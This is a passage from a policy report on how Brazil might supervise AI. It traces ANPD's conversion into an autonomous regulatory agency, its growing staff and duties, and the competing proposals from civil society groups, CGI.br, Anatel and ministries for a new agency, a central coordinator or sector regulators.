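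A sandbox with three firms cannot show that ANPD could supervise a whole economy. The firms volunteered and want to cooperate, unlike a company that is hiding a fault or contesting a fine. The selection criteria also favoured systems that use personal data, which is the area ANPD knows best. ANPD may not be able to draw on the university's expertise for hundreds of investigations.

The sandbox has also been only a limited test of coordination so far. One form covers which sector authorities are relevant to a product and where their powers overlap, which is close to what a coordinator would have to work out. But the meetings that ANPD lists for the first cycle involved only its own staff, the companies and the university, with no health or transport regulator.

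### From the Presidency to a regulatory agency

When ANPD first argued that it should supervise AI, it was less independent than Anatel. Law 13,853 of 8 July 2019 had created it inside the Presidency of the Republic, and its first directors were not appointed until 6 November 2020. The directors had fixed terms, but the authority depended on the Presidency for money and staff.

Provisional Measure 1,124 began to change this in 2022. Provisional measures take effect immediately but lapse unless Congress approves them. Congress turned this one into Law 14,460 of 25 October 2022, which made ANPD an *autarquia de natureza especial*, a public body with its own legal personality. The law firm Demarest notes that ANPD could then go to court to defend collective rights.

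Provisional Measure 1,317 of 2025 made ANPD a regulatory agency, and Congress confirmed the change in Law 15,352 of 25 February 2026. ANPD is now subject to the 2019 general law on federal regulatory agencies. It is attached to the Ministry of Justice but has autonomy over its decisions, administration and finances.

*Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) also establishes a career in data protection regulation. The law's annex puts this career on the same pay table as regulatory careers at Anatel and the health and energy agencies, so ANPD can compete with them for specialists, at least on salary.

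In slides for the Chamber of Deputies, ANPD's president put the number of permanent posts at 200, with up to 213 temporary staff (Ortunho Junior, 2025, *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*). The law converts existing federal posts, so ANPD could gain staff without extra spending. *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (Presidência da República, 2026) also transferred 66 commissioned posts and functions to the agency.

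ANPD had said in its 2024 amendments that an autonomous AI authority should not be subordinate to a ministry, and that its directors should have fixed terms and security in office. One of its reasons was that the authority would also regulate the public sector. If a ministry used AI to decide who receives a benefit, for example, ANPD might have to suspend the system, and its directors could do so without risking dismissal by the minister.

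Financial autonomy is worth less, because an agency can manage its own budget and still have too little money, as Anatel's small discretionary budget shows. The guarantees ANPD has gained also would not stop the ministers on the proposed AI council from setting guidelines for it.

### New duties and new staff

ANPD became a regulatory agency just as its workload grew. The ECA Digital, a law of 17 September 2025 on protecting children online, needed an autonomous authority to enforce it, and the government chose ANPD. The agency added three items on the law to its regulatory agenda. Two decrees in 2026 gave it further work on the duties of internet companies and on protecting women online.

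Part of this work is AI supervision. In mid-2026, ANPD planned to ask selected providers of AI-based applications, along with other apps and app stores, how they were complying with the two decrees. It also monitors AI tools that produce sexualised images of people without their consent. Its new duties extend to the design of digital services and the handling of illegal content, which partly answers the objection that ANPD knows only about personal data. But the time inspectors spend checking age controls in app stores is time they can't spend auditing AI systems such as hiring software.

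ANPD is also investigating more companies. Palhares (2026), a lawyer who had previously seen the agency as mainly educational, counted 24 cases that could lead to penalties, opened by the end of July 2026, as well as 6 inspections, 20 monitoring procedures and 22 investigations of security incidents. The total of 72 is a sign of a more active regulator, though it covers all of ANPD's work, not only AI.

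The agency grew from 50 people in 2021 to 157 in 2025, according to Ortunho Junior's slides. In April 2026, Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, put its potential workforce at more than 400, counting permanent, temporary and commissioned staff. Lobato reported about 500 in September. The estimates may count different groups, but even the lower one is more than twice the 2025 figure. Many of these people will still be new to the job if Congress passes an AI law in 2027.

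ANPD's technological innovation department is setting up a centre to address the shortage of AI expertise. The department grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. Its head, Lucas Anjos, helped write the 2023 analysis and sits on the sandbox commission. He says ANPD needs the centre for its existing duties, whatever happens to the AI bills.

That makes the centre a sensible investment even if another body becomes the coordinator, but it also means that the centre would have to divide its time between AI supervision under a new law and its other work. ANPD's next sandbox, planned for 2027, will test technology for complying with the ECA Digital.

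## New agency, existing agency or sector regulators: what others want

Both AI bills make ANPD the coordinator, but deputies were still hearing about other designs in 2025. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) lists the choices left open in that year's hearings. One was whether to create a new regulator or strengthen ANPD and Anatel. Congress could also pass a law of principles and leave each sector's regulator to apply it.

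| | New AI agency | Existing body as coordinator | Sector regulators under a law of principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, with a whole new organisation to build | More staff for a body that already exists | Some AI staff at every regulator |
| Speed | Slow | Faster, if the body has spare capacity | Fast in regulated industries, but nothing happens elsewhere |
| Specialisation | AI itself | AI alongside older duties | The industry that uses the AI |
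| Independence | Depends on the law that creates it | ANPD and Anatel already have legal autonomy | Varies from one regulator to another |
| Coherence | Common rules, but an overlap with ANPD on personal data | Common general rules | Rights may differ between industries |

The digital rights groups and the internet steering committee that have published positions want a central authority. They accept ANPD in that role, with varying enthusiasm. They disagree mainly over how much control it should have over regulators such as Anatel.

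### A new agency

A new agency could hire AI specialists to work only on AI. ANPD also has to enforce the LGPD and the law on protecting children online with many of the same staff. A new agency would also be less likely to treat every AI system as a data protection problem, as ANPD might, or as a network problem, as Anatel might.

It is hard to say who supports this design, because Rodrigues and colleagues record the idea without linking speakers' names to what they said. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of the internet policy laboratory LAPIN, come fairly close to supporting it in a technical note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. They welcomed the creation of a central body when PL 2338 did not yet name one, but they did not insist on a new agency and were willing to accept ANPD.

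The main objection to a new agency is the time it would take. ANPD became a full regulatory agency about seven years after the LGPD passed. If an AI agency developed at that pace, companies would have legal duties for years before anyone could properly enforce them. The president would also have to propose the new agency, and the government has chosen ANPD.

ANPD already has directors with fixed terms, a career structure and experience of running cases, all of which a new agency would have to build. A new agency would also have to share many investigations with ANPD, because so many AI systems use personal data. ANPD does have to recruit AI specialists too, so supporters of a new agency could argue that using ANPD saves less time than it seems. Even so, a new agency makes sense mainly as a fallback if ANPD proves unable to do the job.

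### An existing body as coordinator

Azevedo and colleagues argued that the main benefit of a central authority would be a more uniform interpretation of the law, which would steer companies towards practices that protect people's rights. They cared more about the authority's independence than about which body took the role.

One reason was that the authority would have to supervise other parts of the state. The note called for bans on biometric identification in public security and on predictive policing, and for the authority to have the power to ban other uses. The authority would sometimes have to tell the police to stop using a system, which would be difficult if a minister could dismiss its directors or overturn its decisions. Azevedo and colleagues therefore asked for secure terms for directors, control over the budget and no right of appeal to a ministry.

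In 2023, they saw no problem in extending the remit of "an authority such as" ANPD, provided that its powers, funding, staff numbers and expertise grew as well. ANPD has since met much of the condition on independence and hired many more people, although its budget is a weaker point.

The note also proposed that the authority make up for a small staff by accrediting universities, research centres and civil society groups to take part in audits, with protection for trade secrets. PL 2338 now contains a similar power to accredit institutions to access data for audits and research. ANPD already relies on the University of São Paulo for its sandbox, so it has some experience with this approach.

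CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) is much clearer in supporting ANPD by name. CGI.br is Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, business, civil society and technical experts and oversees the .br domain. It welcomed the choice of ANPD as consistent with the agency's work on the LGPD and on protecting children online.

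CGI.br also wanted the SIA to respect the legal powers of sector regulators, and it asked for proportionate rules in industries that have no regulator. Anatel's regulatory staff asked for something close to this two months later. The committee's backing carries some weight because its members come from different sectors, but it also has ties to ANPD. It has a seat on the national data protection council, and its operating arm, NIC.br, has a cooperation agreement with the agency.

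After the government submitted PL 6237, CGI.br (2026) compared the two bills in a note. It described the proposed ministerial council as the highest authority in the new system but did not object to putting ministers above ANPD. In most of the note, CGI.br argues that it should sit on CRIA, the advisory committee for civil society and business, because it already publishes research on AI, organises public debates and runs courses. These are good reasons for an advisory seat, though it would not give CGI.br a vote on the rules.

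### How strong a coordinator

The digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil wants a much stronger authority than CGI.br does. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), it argues that PL 2338 creates conflicts between the coordinating authority and the sector regulators, and that these would lead to contradictory rules. Its amendments would let the authority:

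- make general rules on an open list of subjects;
- set the parameters on which sector regulators must base their own rules;
- revise a sector regulator's decision about whether a system is high-risk;
- take priority in opening investigations, and invite sector regulators to join them;
- have the final say within the administration on what the law means.

These amendments resemble what ANPD requested in 2024, but ANPD wanted to be the only body that could impose penalties under the AI law, whereas Data Privacy Brasil would let sector regulators keep their power to punish. The organisation's position also differs from the legal opinion it commissioned from Palma, who wanted to restrict the authority's general rules to defined cases.

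Such a strong coordinator could delay sector regulators. Under the proposed wording, they could issue specific rules only on the basis of parameters ANPD had already set. Anatel might have decided what rule it wanted for customer-service systems and still have to wait for ANPD. The wait could be long, because each ANPD rule would first need a public consultation, a hearing and an impact analysis. ANPD has also been slow to work through its regulatory agenda.

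Data Privacy Brasil could answer that a few broad parameters are quicker to write than detailed rules, and that companies would lose more time to contradictory requirements than to waiting for ANPD. The first point depends on ANPD keeping the parameters broad, which the amendments would not require. A deadline would help, because if ANPD missed it, the sector regulator could issue its rule and adjust it later.

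The amendments also contain a contradiction. They keep the phrase in Article 16 that gives sector regulators precedence on technical questions, but they let the coordinating authority revise a sector regulator's classification of a system. A phone company could persuade Anatel that its system was not high-risk and then have to make the same case to ANPD, where it would have a right of defence but could not rely on Anatel's answer.

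Data Privacy Brasil wants a strong central authority but criticises ANPD, the body that would fill the role. It says ANPD has done too little about companies that use their customers' personal data to train AI by default, and names X, LinkedIn and Meta. The LGPD gives people a right to object to some uses of their data, but Data Privacy Brasil considers this right ineffective in practice and wants the AI law to include an explicit right to object to AI training.

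ANPD's unfinished work also gives reason to doubt its capacity. In *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, Queiroz (2026) reported in November that 78% of the agency's penalty cases were unfinished. 28 cases were still open, which implies a total of about 36. Some LGPD regulations that Queiroz considers essential were also pending. The percentage is high partly because ANPD opened many of the cases recently. But 36 cases in six years is few for an agency that would have to supervise every use of AI without a sector regulator.

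ANPD will also have to prepare for an AI law under a new president, because its first, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, completed a six-year term in November 2026.

None of these groups proposes Anatel as coordinator. Data Privacy Brasil mentions Anatel and the health regulator Anvisa as examples of regulators with technical expertise in their sectors. The group wants such regulators to carry out regular audits, tell the coordinating authority about high-risk systems and publish annual reports.

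### A law of principles for sector regulators

The Chamber already passed a bill based mainly on principles, PL 21/2020, in September 2021. According to Azevedo and colleagues, it did so under an urgent procedure and without broad public participation. Critics objected that the bill lacked a proper enforcement system and did not require an algorithmic impact assessment. People harmed by an AI system would also have had to prove that someone was at fault, which is difficult when even the developers cannot fully explain what the system did.

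The Senate responded by appointing a commission of 18 legal experts, whose December 2022 draft became PL 2338. The deputies must now decide whether to replace their own approach with a much more demanding one.

The best argument for the lighter approach is that risks differ widely between industries. A wrong medical diagnosis and a wrong credit score require different tests, and the health regulator and the Central Bank already know the companies involved. Established regulators can also start early, as Anatel did with its AI principles for telecoms.

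Balbino of Anatel and Ferreira of the Brazilian Mint leaned towards this design when they spoke in the Senate in 2023. Anatel's regulatory staff have since accepted a central coordinator, so it has lost some support among the regulators who would benefit from this design.

The biggest problem with relying on sector regulators is that some activities have no regulator. A shop that uses software to reject job applicants would have to follow the principles, but the applicants might have no regulator to complain to. Rights could also vary for no good reason. If AI systems refused someone a loan, a health plan and a phone contract, that person might be entitled to a detailed explanation from one company but only a single sentence from another.

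Defenders of the sector approach could give one body responsibility for activities that no existing regulator covers, and set up a forum where regulators settle their differences. If that body also ran the forum, it would already be a modest coordinator, and the remaining question would be whether its rules should bind Anatel and the other regulators. Senators Portinho and de Jesus opposed even the gap-filling power, without which the applicants in the example would have nobody to turn to under the AI law.

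Companies have reasons to disagree with each other about this. A phone operator or a bank has dealt with the same regulator for years and may not want a second one. A software company that sells the same product to banks, hospitals and shops has more to gain from common rules and a single interpretation of them.

### Ministries and the Justice Ministry dispute

The ministers of management, social communication and justice signed the memorandum that accompanied PL 6237. CGI.br says the government submitted the bill to avoid a defect of initiative.

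The ministers of communications, science and technology, and finance were not among the signatories. Anatel falls under the Ministry of Communications, which is separate from the social communication department that handles the government's publicity and media policy. The science ministry coordinates the national AI plan, which includes work on regulation and governance. The three ministers' absence does not show that they oppose ANPD, since the bill went to Congress as the president's proposal. They can still negotiate over the new council, because PL 6237 does not name the ministries that would sit on it and all three could reasonably claim a seat.

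The Justice Ministry supported the bill that would strengthen ANPD but also has ambitions of its own. On 21 September 2026, Machado da Costa reported fears in the technology sector that ANPD would lose influence over the regulation of large platforms (*Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*). A new initiative from the ministry had added to concern that parts of the government were competing to define the rules.

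That dispute was about digital platforms, not about who should coordinate AI supervision, and companies' fears do not prove that ANPD has lost any power. But a similar dispute could arise over AI. ANPD's directors can decide a case without the minister's permission, but a ministry can still announce policies, draft decrees and shape the debate before the agency finishes a consultation. Companies probably find an agency with published procedures more predictable than a ministry, whose priorities can change with each minister.

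*Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital* (Queiroz, 2026) describes Provisional Measure 1,405 of 3 December, which splits the Ministry of Justice and Public Security in two. The Justice Ministry keeps digital rights and gains Abin, the national intelligence agency. A new Ministry of Public Security takes over the federal police and cybercrime.

The measure does not mention ANPD. Queiroz thinks the most consistent reading is that ANPD stays with the Justice Ministry. If so, the intelligence agency and the data protection regulator would both be under the same ministry. This is not necessarily a conflict, because ANPD is legally autonomous, but the arrangement would make that autonomy more important.

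The new security ministry may matter more for AI. It will set rules for handling and sharing data, including confidential data, across the public security system. The LGPD's general rules do not apply to data that the authorities process solely for public security. ANPD can give technical opinions and request impact reports on that processing, but it lacks its ordinary enforcement powers. Mistakes in this area can be serious, and Azevedo and colleagues cite reports of wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. PL 2338 could extend ANPD's reach to some police systems, which would give the security ministry a reason to seek a role in the SIA too.

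### Who spoke at the Chamber's hearings

The Chamber's special committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025. Rodrigues and colleagues, who work at Data Privacy Brasil, classified the speakers from the second hearing onwards, since the first dealt only with the committee's work plan. Of these speakers, 33.1% came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. These shares add up to 97.4%, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that counting speakers with more than one affiliation differently could change them.

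The balance was different at the 6 August hearing on governance, where 57.1% of the speakers came from government, 28.6% from the private sector, 14.3% from civil society and none from the technical and scientific community. These percentages fit a panel of seven, four of them officials. So the public bodies that stood to gain or lose powers had the largest presence when deputies discussed how to divide those powers. A week later, at the hearing on competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from the private sector and none from civil society or academia.

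Attendance at the hearings does not measure influence, because a single speaker can persuade a rapporteur and companies can also make their case in uncounted private meetings. Rodrigues and colleagues also did not check whether groups that presented themselves as civil society were independent of business, so the categories are imperfect. The hearings were only one stage of the debate. Regional and international seminars began on 10 October 2025, and in November CGI.br said it would comment again once the Chamber's rapporteur had presented a text.
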